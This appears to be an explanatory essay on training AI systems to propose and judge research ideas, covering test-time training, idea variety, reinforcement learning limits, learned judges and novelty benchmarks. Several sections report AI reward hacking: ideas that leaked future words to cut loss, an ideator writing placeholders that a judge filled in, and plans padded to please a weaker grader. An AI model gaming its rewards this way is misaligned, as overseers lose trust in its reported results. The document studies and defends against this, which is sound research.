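| Mostly the best attempts, with β adjusted | Yes | 1,203 |
| Mostly the best attempts, with β fixed | Yes | 1,484 |
| The average | Yes | 1,986 |
| Nothing (no training) | Yes | 2,061 |
| Mostly the best attempts, with β adjusted | No | 5,274 |
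| The average | No | 5,329 |
| Nothing (no training) | No | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference. When every attempt started from scratch, the choice of objective hardly mattered, presumably because no single attempt could get far enough. When attempts built on earlier solutions, training for the average saved only 75 microseconds compared with not training at all, while training for the best saved 858. These are single runs on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions. But the gap is large, and it is what we would expect from the arithmetic of averages and maximums.

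AlphaEvolve corresponds roughly to the "no training" row that starts from earlier solutions, because it stores earlier attempts and uses hand-designed rules to turn them into new prompts, while its language model stays fixed. It set several mathematical records this way, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues beat one of them by asking GPT-OSS 120B for 25,600 independent answers and keeping the best.

Applying TTT-Discover to research ideas would take much more compute. Each attempt at Si and colleagues' pre-training task takes 25 minutes on eight GPUs, so 25,600 attempts would take about 85,000 GPU-hours. The method also needs a graded score, because it can't yet use a pass-or-fail one. And it is designed to produce one excellent solution, so the trained model need not be any better at the next problem. It shows that a model can learn to have better ideas about a problem while working on it, but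 not that a model can learn research taste.

### Keeping the ideas varied

Another remedy is to reward variety directly. Si and colleagues tried three quick fixes on the mathematics task. They showed the ideator a changing selection of earlier results, gave it a bonus for longer output, and penalized it for reusing the words of earlier ideas. The length bonus kept the reasoning long, but the total reward stopped rising. The penalty kept the wording varied, and the scores rose about as much as before. Si and colleagues stopped these runs early, so the fixes might have done better with more time.

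Penalizing repeated words may also have been the wrong remedy. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an ideator in *REI*. During training, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in the underlying methods changed by 18% to 29%, so the ideator was describing the same few kinds of idea in different words.

In Zou and colleagues' study, more accurate feedback made mode collapse worse, with more of the ideas coming from a single family of methods. The reward came from a learned judge, a model that predicts whether an idea will work without running it. The study compared three judges, which ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. The most common family of methods made up 49% of the ideas with the least accurate judge, 59% with the middle one and 63% with the most accurate. A more accurate judge ranks the currently successful family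 higher more consistently, so training concentrates on it faster. If rewards from running experiments behave the same way, cleaner experiments won't prevent mode collapse by themselves.

Their remedy is to label each idea with its family and lower the reward for families that usually score well, except for the best idea in each family. On a benchmark built from the nanoGPT speedrun's records, the most common family made up 34% of ideas, compared with 62% under standard training. In a 30-round simulation that replayed the recorded gains, the model with more varied ideas accumulated 25% more improvement, because any one family eventually runs out of good changes.

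Zou and colleagues also tested real ideas on a company's product recommendation system, where a coding agent implemented each one and ran the experiment.

| Who proposed the ideas | First choice worked | At least one of the top three worked |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 46% |
| Trained ideator | 68% | 79% |
| Trained ideator with the variety remedy | 69% | 83% |

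The variety remedy added little here. Most of the advantage came from training on the history of the code, which records thousands of changes that people tried and what happened afterwards. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to have better ideas from the results of experiments, although other people had already run those experiments. The trained ideator has only 8 billion parameters. But an idea counted as having "worked" if it reduced the system's prediction error at all, so the test rewards dependable small improvements and provides little evidence about breakthroughs.

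*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) uses a measure of the model's uncertainty to guide its attempts at a single problem. This version found better solutions than ordinary test-time training on three of four mathematical problems and nearly tied on the fourth. By the end, its attempts were about as varied as if it used two or three methods equally often, while the ordinary version had mostly settled on one. On a circle-packing problem, it matched TTT-Discover's result with 384 attempts instead of 25,600. So variety can reduce the number of experiments needed as well as improve the final result, at least on problems with an exact score.

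### Cheating on the experiment

A more powerful search for high scores is also better at finding mistakes in the scoring. While developing the pre-training task, Si and colleagues ran into reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. A language model learns by predicting each word from the words before it. Several of the AI's ideas changed the attention mechanism, which compares words with one another, in a way that let the model see the words it was supposed to predict. The model then had a very low loss, or prediction error, although it had learned nothing useful.

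Si and colleagues blocked this by making the model predict one word at a time in the final test, so the later words weren't available to it. They also kept all the evaluation settings fixed. For the mathematics task, they put the scoring code in a separate file that the automatic programmer could neither read nor change.

Test-time training relies on similar checks. TTT-Discover gives a reward of zero to a GPU program that returns wrong answers or runs too long, and to a mathematical construction that breaks the rules of the problem. *CURIO* (2026), which also trains on a single problem, runs every candidate in an isolated environment with a time limit and gives zero to any that fails a feasibility check. Such checks stop only the tricks someone has anticipated. The leak of future words got through until Si and colleagues noticed it and rewrote the test.

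An idea that follows the rules but doesn't help outside the test is harder to catch. TTT-Discover's fast GPU program uses less precise numbers for some calculations. The contest's organizers confirmed that the rules allow this, but warned that it could make full-sized calculations unstable. The system also improved the standard score for removing noise from genetic data, but the biologist who reviewed the result cautioned that a better score may not lead to better biology.

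The natural defence is to test the winner under conditions not used in the search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed their GPU programs on only one type of chip during training, and the programs also beat the best human entries on three other types. They scored the noise-removal method on two datasets kept out of training. Si and colleagues did not test their best recipes on larger models or other data, so nobody knows whether a laboratory could use them.

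### Does training create new strategies?

Even a perfect reward might have a limited effect if reinforcement learning can only make a model repeat what it could already do. Researchers have argued about this since *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards, which are computed by an automatic check. The paper measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k with a large k measures how many it can solve at all.

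The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original "base" models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

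Later work has found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues let a base model write answers but substituted the trained model's next word wherever the two models preferred different ones, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Changing 4% of the words is a larger intervention than it sounds, because one word can redirect everything after it, but the base model clearly had most of the necessary skill.

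The replies mostly concern tasks in which a model acts, sees what happens and acts again. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, with the second using terms found in the first. On 100 of these, the trained model solved five that the base model couldn't solve in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model could solve. The researchers treat this as a real expansion of the model's abilities, but the numbers are small. In the same comparison on mathematics problems that the training didn't cover, the trained model gained three and lost three, which suggests that chance alone can produce a few gains and losses.

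*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for an agent that searches through documents. After training, its best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to rule out the base model catching up, since Yue and colleagues often saw that happen only with more attempts. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports results for up to 1,024 attempts with a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. This would mean that training first expands the range of problems a model can solve, as one side claims, and later mainly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve, as the other side claims.

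Other experiments suggest what the early phase depends on. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies to test whether a model could combine facts it had memorized with facts in its prompt. Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine them only if it had already mastered each skill separately. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models to abandon an approach after it had failed. If too few groups of attempts contained a success, training only strengthened the model's old habits. Above a threshold, the model learned to switch approaches and did so in other cases too. The study covers one narrow kind of task and mainly one algorithm, but its result is consistent with reinforcement learning needing occasional successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points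 out that the model has no such successes on the problems that most need a new way of reasoning.

For research ideas, whether training gives a model new ideas or only makes existing ones more likely matters less in practice than in theory. Suppose a base model proposes an excellent idea once in 1,000 attempts. Finding it through 25-minute experiments on eight GPUs would take about 3,300 GPU-hours on average. If training made the idea appear once in ten attempts, finding it would take about 33. Both models could produce the idea, but only the trained one would be likely to do so within a typical project's budget. Training has plenty of room to make such gains. For all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested, the share of problems the base model could solve within 256 attempts was over 40 percentage points higher than the share the trained model solved on its first try.

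In Si and colleagues' experiment, training made the model favor safe ideas and did not make its best ideas easier to find. A better training objective could correct that, but it would still rely on ideas the base model sometimes proposes. If this limit holds, research ability should improve roughly in step with base models, and training would help each generation produce its best ideas more reliably. If enough early successes can instead teach a model a new way of choosing experiments, its research ability could change considerably within a single training run.

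## Can AI learn to recognise good ideas without testing them?

Si and colleagues' automated system takes 25 minutes to test one idea for training a small model. A model trained to judge ideas can score thousands in that time because it doesn't run any of them. Developers train these judges on records of what researchers have cited, accepted, preferred or found to work. The judges need to predict success better than the reviewers in the Stanford studies, who worked from written proposals.

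### From comparisons to a reward

It is easier to say which of two ideas is better than to give each a mark out of ten, so the training data usually consists of pairs with a known winner. The judge gives idea i a score sᵢ, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that idea i beats idea j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions.

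For each training pair, the algorithm adjusts the judge's internal numbers to raise the probability that the judge gives to the actual winner. The size of the adjustment scales with the probability that the judge gave to the wrong result, which is 0.27 if it scored the winner 1 point above the loser and 0.73 if it scored the winner 1 point below. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small judges this way on 19,670 pairs. Some pairs came from peer reviews and citations, and others were synthetic, such as an idea and a deliberately worsened copy.

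The judge's score then replaces the experiment's score in reinforcement learning. Some judges compare two ideas without scoring them. In that case, each idea the ideator writes for a request is compared with every other idea for that request, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

### Citations and reviews

Citations are a plentiful record of what researchers find useful. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons in writing and picks one. During training it receives a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

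The best version was right on 82.7% of new pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. A pair counts as right only if the model picks the same paper whichever comes first, so a model that always picks the first one scores zero. Part of what small models learn is therefore consistency. The smallest model's score rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. Accuracy improved smoothly with more data, with each doubling adding about the same number of points.

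Papers also get cited because their authors are well known or their topics are fashionable. To test the effect of reputation, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, from the same quarter and on similar subjects. Training still raised accuracy by about ten points, so the judge had not simply learned to spot work from famous groups. The effect of fashion is harder to remove because it is part of what citations measure. In one example, the judge correctly favoured a paper on optimization algorithms after weighing, among other things, the relevance of its topic and its "citation momentum". A laboratory wants to know whether a technique will improve its model, and predicting how many people will write about the technique doesn't answer that question.

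Abstracts also tend to report how well a method worked, which a proposal can't do. Xin and colleagues converted papers into anonymous proposals, each with a research question, a motivation, a method and a plan for experiments. Scientific Judge picked the proposal from the more cited paper 60.6% of the time. It picked the idea behind an accepted conference paper over the idea behind a rejected one 51.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Tong and colleagues had reported 88.5% for predicting which of two conference papers got better reviews. The two tests use pairs selected in different ways, so the lack of results in the proposals may not explain the whole drop.

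Xin and colleagues' better judge was right on 72.4% of the citation pairs and 67.8% of the review pairs, ahead of all 23 alternatives they tested. Judges trained on only one kind of signal did not transfer well to others. Reviews arrive sooner than citations and are less a measure of popularity, but they also concern finished papers. When people compared only the ideas behind 200 pairs of papers, they picked the paper that had done better 84.5% of the time, so perhaps one outcome in six reflects something other than the idea.

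One of the two judges also agreed with experts on all 50 pairs that compared a human idea with an AI idea. But its training data included such pairs, so it may have learned to recognise AI writing, which would not help it rank ideas from a single source. On pairs of two AI ideas, it agreed with the experts 91% of the time, the same rate as a language model with no special training.

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of their judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up. Nobody has carried out its proposals, but three other language models compared them with proposals from the same model before training, and preferred the trained model's 81.5% of the time. When the judge's untrained base model provided the reward instead, the resulting model still won 73.0% of its comparisons. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from learning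 what language models in general rate highly, and little from citations.

### Checklists and debates

A published paper contains a solution as well as a record of success. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model read thousands of machine-learning papers and write, for each, a research goal and a rubric, a checklist of ten things that a good plan must include. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read when they use software tools. Its checklist required, among other things, that the method run without human help and have a way to determine when to stop revising. The model being trained to plan is given only the goal. A frozen copy of the original model grades the plan against the checklist, and the reward is the share of items that the plan satisfies. Grading is easier than planning because the grader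 is also given the checklist.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. However, they found the trained model's plan more feasible only 36% of the time. A checklist rewards a plan for including more things, and the grader was bad at noticing unnecessary ones. People also still choose the goals, so this method trains a model to design projects but not to choose them.

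Still, reinforcement learning with the checklists worked better than imitation in a preliminary test with a smaller model. Training the model to imitate summaries of the published solutions reduced the share of checklist items it satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%, whereas reinforcement learning raised the share to 21.7%.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether the ideator has rediscovered the published idea. They chose it because language models are better at detecting similarity than novelty. The ideator receives a research question taken from an accepted paper. Two "analyst" models break the ideator's answer and the paper's into main parts and argue over whether the methods match. An "evaluator" model then gives a reward of 1 or 0.

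On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, a single model acting as judge was right about 85% of the ideas it accepted. The debate was right about every idea it accepted, but it accepted only 30% of the ideas that the experts considered matches. This trade-off can make sense in reinforcement learning, where wrongly rejecting an idea wastes an attempt but wrongly accepting one trains the model to repeat the mistake. The perfect score is probably inflated, though, because the team used the same examples to compare more than fifty ways of instructing the judge.

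Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model scored higher than the original for novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), and slightly lower for feasibility. It wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it judged best, which may account for some of the difference.

### One researcher's taste

Citations and reviews average the opinions of many people, but good researchers can disagree about what is worth doing. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD students and three language models to rate 2,000 ideas, and trained a separate judge on each rater's ratings. The table gives the share of new pairs of ideas on which a judge predicted the rater's preference.

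| Whose preference | Judge trained on student 1 | Judge trained on student 2 | Judge trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| Student 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.7% | 60.0% | 91.7% |

The students had similar tastes, since a judge trained on one student's ratings predicted the other's choices nearly as well as the first's. The judge trained on Haiku's ratings predicted student 2's choices worse than chance. Developers who replace human ratings with a model's to save money therefore risk training a judge that doesn't match human taste.

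Gu and colleagues used each judge to train a small model to generate research ideas. The students compared its ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and preferred their own model's ideas in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs. With so few pairs, these results could be due to chance.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed only 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms, which is much less work than rating 2,000 ideas. The method starts with a general judge that assesses proposals on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, and then adjusts it to fit each researcher's choices. The general judge is trained by a "teacher" model that has access to what happened after a proposal, including results, citations and later papers. The teacher identifies why the judge got a proposal wrong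 and rewrites the judge's instructions, but the judge itself receives only the proposal.

Adjusting the judge to individual researchers raised its accuracy on new comparisons from 0.680 to 0.693, weighted by how confident the researchers were. The test had 70 comparisons, so the gain amounts to about one more correct answer. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals, so no single ranking can be right for both. A laboratory that trains a judge on taste therefore has to decide which researchers' taste to use.

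### Predicting which method will win

Training on experimental outcomes avoids that decision because the label is a measurement. It also has a practical use. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests research taste, points out that a researcher who can predict a result can skip the experiment and save the computing power for experiments with less certain results.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method won on more benchmarks, and let it search the earlier literature. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method appeared after the model's training data ended. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77%. The gain disappeared when they used the model's own explanations to train it to reason in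 writing before answering.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to predict 45 of the harder pairs in their own specialities, with five people on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. Relying on the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, would have got 27 right. The system did at least as well as the experts, but a lead of two to seven pairs is weak evidence that it was much better. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than they would spend choosing a project of their own.

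A judge could get such pairs right for the wrong reasons, for example by favouring whichever method sounds newer. Wen and colleagues tested for this by checking pairs in which the older or shorter idea won, and by adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas. Accuracy changed little in either test. They then had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81.3% when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it didn't, so the system relied partly on such cues.

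The hardest test used unpublished projects from the Stanford studies, which the model could not have seen. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat its baseline and got 21 of 33 right. Guessing at random would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve.

Small models can learn the same skill, at least within one field. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. It predicted the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Random guessing would score 25%, because the model has to pick the winner whichever idea is presented first. On tasks from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, level with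 GPT-5. One version that had to explain its choices sometimes wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

Newer models need less training for some predictions. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted how a code change would affect a small language model's training in all 36 comparisons, but the change was the same every time, so one correct judgement was enough for all 36. For research ideas, the best results so far come from models trained on past outcomes, according to the survey of earlier work in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026).

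Even a mediocre judge of ideas can save experiments. Suppose that 1 idea in 100 works, and a laboratory tests only the 10% of its ideas that the judge scores highest. If the scores of working and useless ideas follow bell curves of the same width, the results are as follows:

| How often the judge scores a working idea above a useless one | Share of tested ideas that work | Share of working ideas lost |
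|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 64% | 2.2% | 78% |
| 77% | 4.0% | 60% |
| 90% | 6.9% | 31% |

A judge that is right 77% of the time makes each experiment four times as productive, though it rejects more than half of the good ideas. A judge used as a filter therefore becomes more useful gradually as its accuracy improves, and the experiments still reveal its mistakes. If the judge's score is the only reward, those mistakes go undetected.

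### Finding the judge's mistakes

An ideator in training moves towards whatever the judge scores highly, including ideas the judge scores highly by mistake. Suppose the true values of ideas have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the true value plus an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose too that 1 idea in 1,000 is only average but contains a trick that earns it a score of 10. The ideator writes a number of ideas and keeps the one with the highest score.

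| Ideas written | Average score of the chosen idea | Average true value of the chosen idea |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Searching harder helps at first, but then the search starts to find the trick that raises an idea's score without making the idea better. The score keeps rising while the true value falls back to average. This over-optimization happens even though the judge is exactly as accurate on a typical idea as it was at the start.

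Goel and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. The later plans contained unnecessary details that apparently raised the weaker grader's scores. That grader also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while the stronger model rated them as less economical.

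Salimi and colleagues' idea-generating model learned to write a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge, which could see the published abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that it matched the abstract and awarded full marks.

Language-model judges can also be swayed by persuasive writing. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from published papers and wrote 15 versions of each. Some kept the content but used grander or more confident language, while others lost their substance or gained a logical flaw. When a plainly written sound idea competed with a weak one in impressive language, the judges scored the sound idea higher only 55.4% of the time. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that more confident wording often changed a language model's verdict on a whole paper from reject to accept, or the reverse.

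Untested ideas have a further advantage because nothing has yet gone wrong with them. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) paired ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tried. A judge that saw only the text preferred the untested version in 10 of 26 pairs, and giving it access to the literature did not prevent this.

### Protecting the judge

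Goel and colleagues dealt with over-optimization by stopping early and using the model from step 100, before the two graders diverged. This works only if a better judge is available to show when to stop. They point out that a company training the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to use as a judge and would need human experts, so the check would be slow and expensive for the models where it matters most.

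Ji and colleagues trained a small add-on to identify a text's style and keep the judge from rewarding it. With the add-on, the judge scored the sound idea higher 89.9% of the time. The add-on learned from the same kinds of rewriting as in the test, so it may not recognise a new style that an ideator discovers during its own training.

TIGER uses a separate model to rewrite every idea in neutral language, without promotional wording or unsupported certainty, before the taste judge scores it. Another model deducts points for ideas that rest on invented gaps in the literature, repackage existing work, would be hard to test or would matter little if they succeeded. Long answers lose points too. Gu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, retrained the ideator each time and used GPT-5.6 Terra, the language model whose preferences the judge had learned, to compare the results.

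| Part removed | Terra preferred the full system |
|---|---|
| Quality deductions | 69 of 76 pairs |
| Taste judge | 51 of 76 pairs |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 pairs |

The quality deductions mattered most. Without them, the ideator was trained mainly to satisfy an imitation of Terra's judgments, and Terra itself rejected nine out of ten of the resulting ideas, which is strong evidence of over-optimization. The benefit of neutral rewriting is less certain, since chance alone could produce 45 out of 76. But Terra seems to have judged the ideas in the ideators' original wording, and if fine writing affects Terra's judgments too, the test would understate the benefit.

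### Ideas that break with past taste

All these judges learn from the past, and the most valuable ideas may look unlike anything that succeeded before. Salimi and colleagues' reward has this problem by design, since an answer that differs from the published one scores nothing even if it is better. They acknowledge that their judge may favour familiar-looking proposals over "truly paradigm-shifting creativity". Citation data has a similar bias because some important papers go unnoticed for years, and the citation pairs in Xin and colleagues' test come from papers at most a year and a half old.

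An AI judge can score well on new papers even if it fails to recognise good ideas that break with earlier research. Scientific Judge was right on 83.1% of pairs of papers from 2025, the year after its training data ended, but most research in any year continues the previous year's work. If 1 pair in 1,000 contains a real break with earlier research, a judge could get all of those pairs wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

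A model's taste in research ideas may go out of date. When Wen and colleagues trained the older GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs, its accuracy reached only 53.7%. Its general knowledge ended in September 2021, almost three years before GPT-4.1's. Wen and colleagues suspect that up-to-date knowledge of AI research matters, though GPT-3.5 is also a weaker model, which may explain part of its low accuracy.

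Judges trained on outcomes have the best chance of valuing an unfashionable idea, because a method that nobody liked can still do well in an experiment. Wen and colleagues' system even leaned slightly towards novelty. It was right 82% of the time when the winning idea relied more on new conceptual frameworks and 61% of the time when it didn't. But its training data came from published papers, so it included only ideas that someone had found appealing enough to try, write up and get accepted, and no outcomes for ideas that researchers had dismissed without trying.

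A laboratory that tested only the ideas its judge scored highly would make this gap permanent, because it would never find out which rejected ideas were good. It could instead use a small part of its computing power to test ideas that score badly, or ideas on which judges trained on different researchers disagree, and retrain the judge on the results. The judge could then learn to score a new kind of idea highly, but only as fast as the experiments produced successful examples.

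## How good and how new are the ideas AI produces now?

To know whether any of this training has worked, a developer has to measure both how good and how new a model's ideas are. For example, a proposal to sort a language model's training data by the phase of the moon is almost certainly new, because nobody thinks it is worth trying.

### Measuring novelty

The simplest way to judge ideas is to ask experts. The Stanford reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but that advantage disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. Experts also can't recognise a copied idea unless they know the original. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) recorded researchers discussing why they had scored the same proposals differently. In 9% of the disagreements, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 17%, one had misread the proposal.

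A program can instead measure how far an idea is from existing papers. It turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and finds the published paper whose list is closest to the idea's. This takes very little compute, but the moon-phase idea would score well on novelty. Ordinary sparse attention might too, if a model called it "selective reading windows" and explained it in terms of how librarians work. Zou and colleagues' ideator similarly tended to describe the same few kinds of idea in different words.

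A more careful check is to search the literature for each idea. *TasteVal* gives models and human experts the same open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. To assess originality, it used Claude Fable 5.0 to search the web for up to 100 steps per solution and sort 540 solutions from 18 models into four classes. The study also labelled the human experts' solutions.

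| Class | Meaning | Share of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | A known recipe with adjusted settings | 20% |
| Composed | Known parts in a new combination | 72% |
| Modified | At least one known part with a changed structure | 8% |
| Invented | At least one part that doesn't exist in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' solutions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Better runs contained more new combinations, and solutions from models older than GPT-5.6 Sol rarely contained modified parts. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, so the result can't show that AI is less inventive than people. It may only show that inventing something isn't necessary to do well on a problem that allows 40 hours on one GPU. Literature searches can also misjudge novelty, because a search that misses the original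 makes a copy look new, and a very thorough one can find some precedent for almost any idea.

The remaining measure compares a model's ideas with papers released after its training data ends, so nobody has to decide whether an idea is new. If the model hasn't seen those papers, a match can't be a copy, and it shows that people found the idea worth pursuing. A proposal that matches nothing is harder to interpret, because it could be a poor idea or a good one that nobody tried. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts compare non-matching AI proposals with non-matching human papers, without knowing which were which. The experts judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. But the human papers had an advantage, because people had already finished and released them, and many failed projects never get that far.

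### Twenty Questions with future papers

Without help, a model will almost never produce the idea of a particular future paper, so a simple matching test gives mostly zeros. Other tests give the model hints, such as keywords or the papers that the later work built on, but they don't measure how much the hints give away. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures this for every hint.

The test resembles the game Twenty Questions. The model asks a multiple-choice question about the unseen paper and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, the guide, is told what the paper is about and picks the right answer. If the first model gave that answer probability p, the answer counts as −log₂ p bits of help. An answer it gave a 50% probability counts as 1 bit, and one it gave a 1-in-1,000 probability counts as about 10. The game continues until the first model proposes an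 idea that a judge accepts as essentially the same as the paper's.

Wen, Ma and Liang illustrate this with ResNet, a well-known design for image-recognition networks. The model's first question is which field the paper belongs to. It gives computer vision a probability of 0.30, so the answer provides 1.74 bits of information. After two more answers, it has received 7.38 bits in total and generates the right idea.

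The total, K, also says something about what the model could do alone. Suppose it answered its own questions at random, using the probabilities it had stated. It would then choose the same answers as the guide with probability

2⁻ᴷ

which is about 1 in 170 for K = 7.38. Other answers might lead to the same idea, so this is a lower bound on the model's chance of producing the idea without help.

The real test used 87 papers from May to September 2026 that topped a daily list of popular AI papers on the website Hugging Face. The researchers first removed any paper that one of the models could recall from its title. To pass, an idea had to include the paper's central object, such as its method, and the mechanism that defined it.

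| Model | Median cost | Cost within which it found 80% of the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69.9 bits | 104.3 bits |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 bits | 141.3 bits |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 bits | 111.0 bits |
| GLM 5.3 (an open model) | 102.4 bits | Not reached |

Needing 70 bits of help guarantees a model only about one chance in a billion trillion of hitting on one particular paper. This is less hopeless than it sounds, because there are a great many other good ideas the model could have instead. Wen, Ma and Liang did not play the game with human researchers, who might also need a lot of help to guess which paper will be popular next month.

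The bit counts are more informative about where models get stuck. In one game, Claude Fable 5 was trying to identify a paper about a library of reusable skills for AI agents. It identified the general field after 12 bits and the idea of a library after 33. After 48, it proposed a shared library with automatic quality control, which was the right direction. It needed another 16 bits to find the paper's organising principle, a map of how the skills relate to one another.

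Opus 5 needed 72 bits on average for the papers it got right. About 15 of these were used to identify the field and the type of contribution, which took every model some bits because the rules made all the options equally likely. Another 44 were used to identify keywords, the concepts that the idea needed. Often none of the model's suggested phrases was right, and it had to guess the first two letters of the missing one before trying again. Opus 5 could therefore get close to a new idea with fairly few bits, but the concept that made the idea work was usually not among its first guesses.

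Training can reduce the number of bits needed to reach an idea. GLM 5.3 has the same base model as GLM 5.2 but different later training. On a looser version of the test, with 40 other papers, the median fell from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3. This raises the guaranteed minimum chance of producing a typical idea by a factor of more than 100 trillion. Some of the gain may come from better questions or more sensible probabilities, which would lower the number of bits even if the model's own ideas were no better. Still, such a large drop is hard to reconcile with the view that further training only makes a model's most common ideas more frequent.

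Combining Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra helped here too. It reduced the median number of bits to 55.8, which makes the guaranteed chance 18,000 times as high as with the best single model. On the looser test, letting Opus 5 reason for longer raised its median from 45.0 to 54.6 bits, whereas combining two separate runs lowered it to 41.6.

The game tests whether a model could produce an idea at least once in a very large number of attempts. A laboratory with such a model would still have to find the good idea among the others.

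### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* tests this second skill in AI safety research, which tries to understand and prevent risks from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. For each question, four of them scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after the discussion. The models have to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

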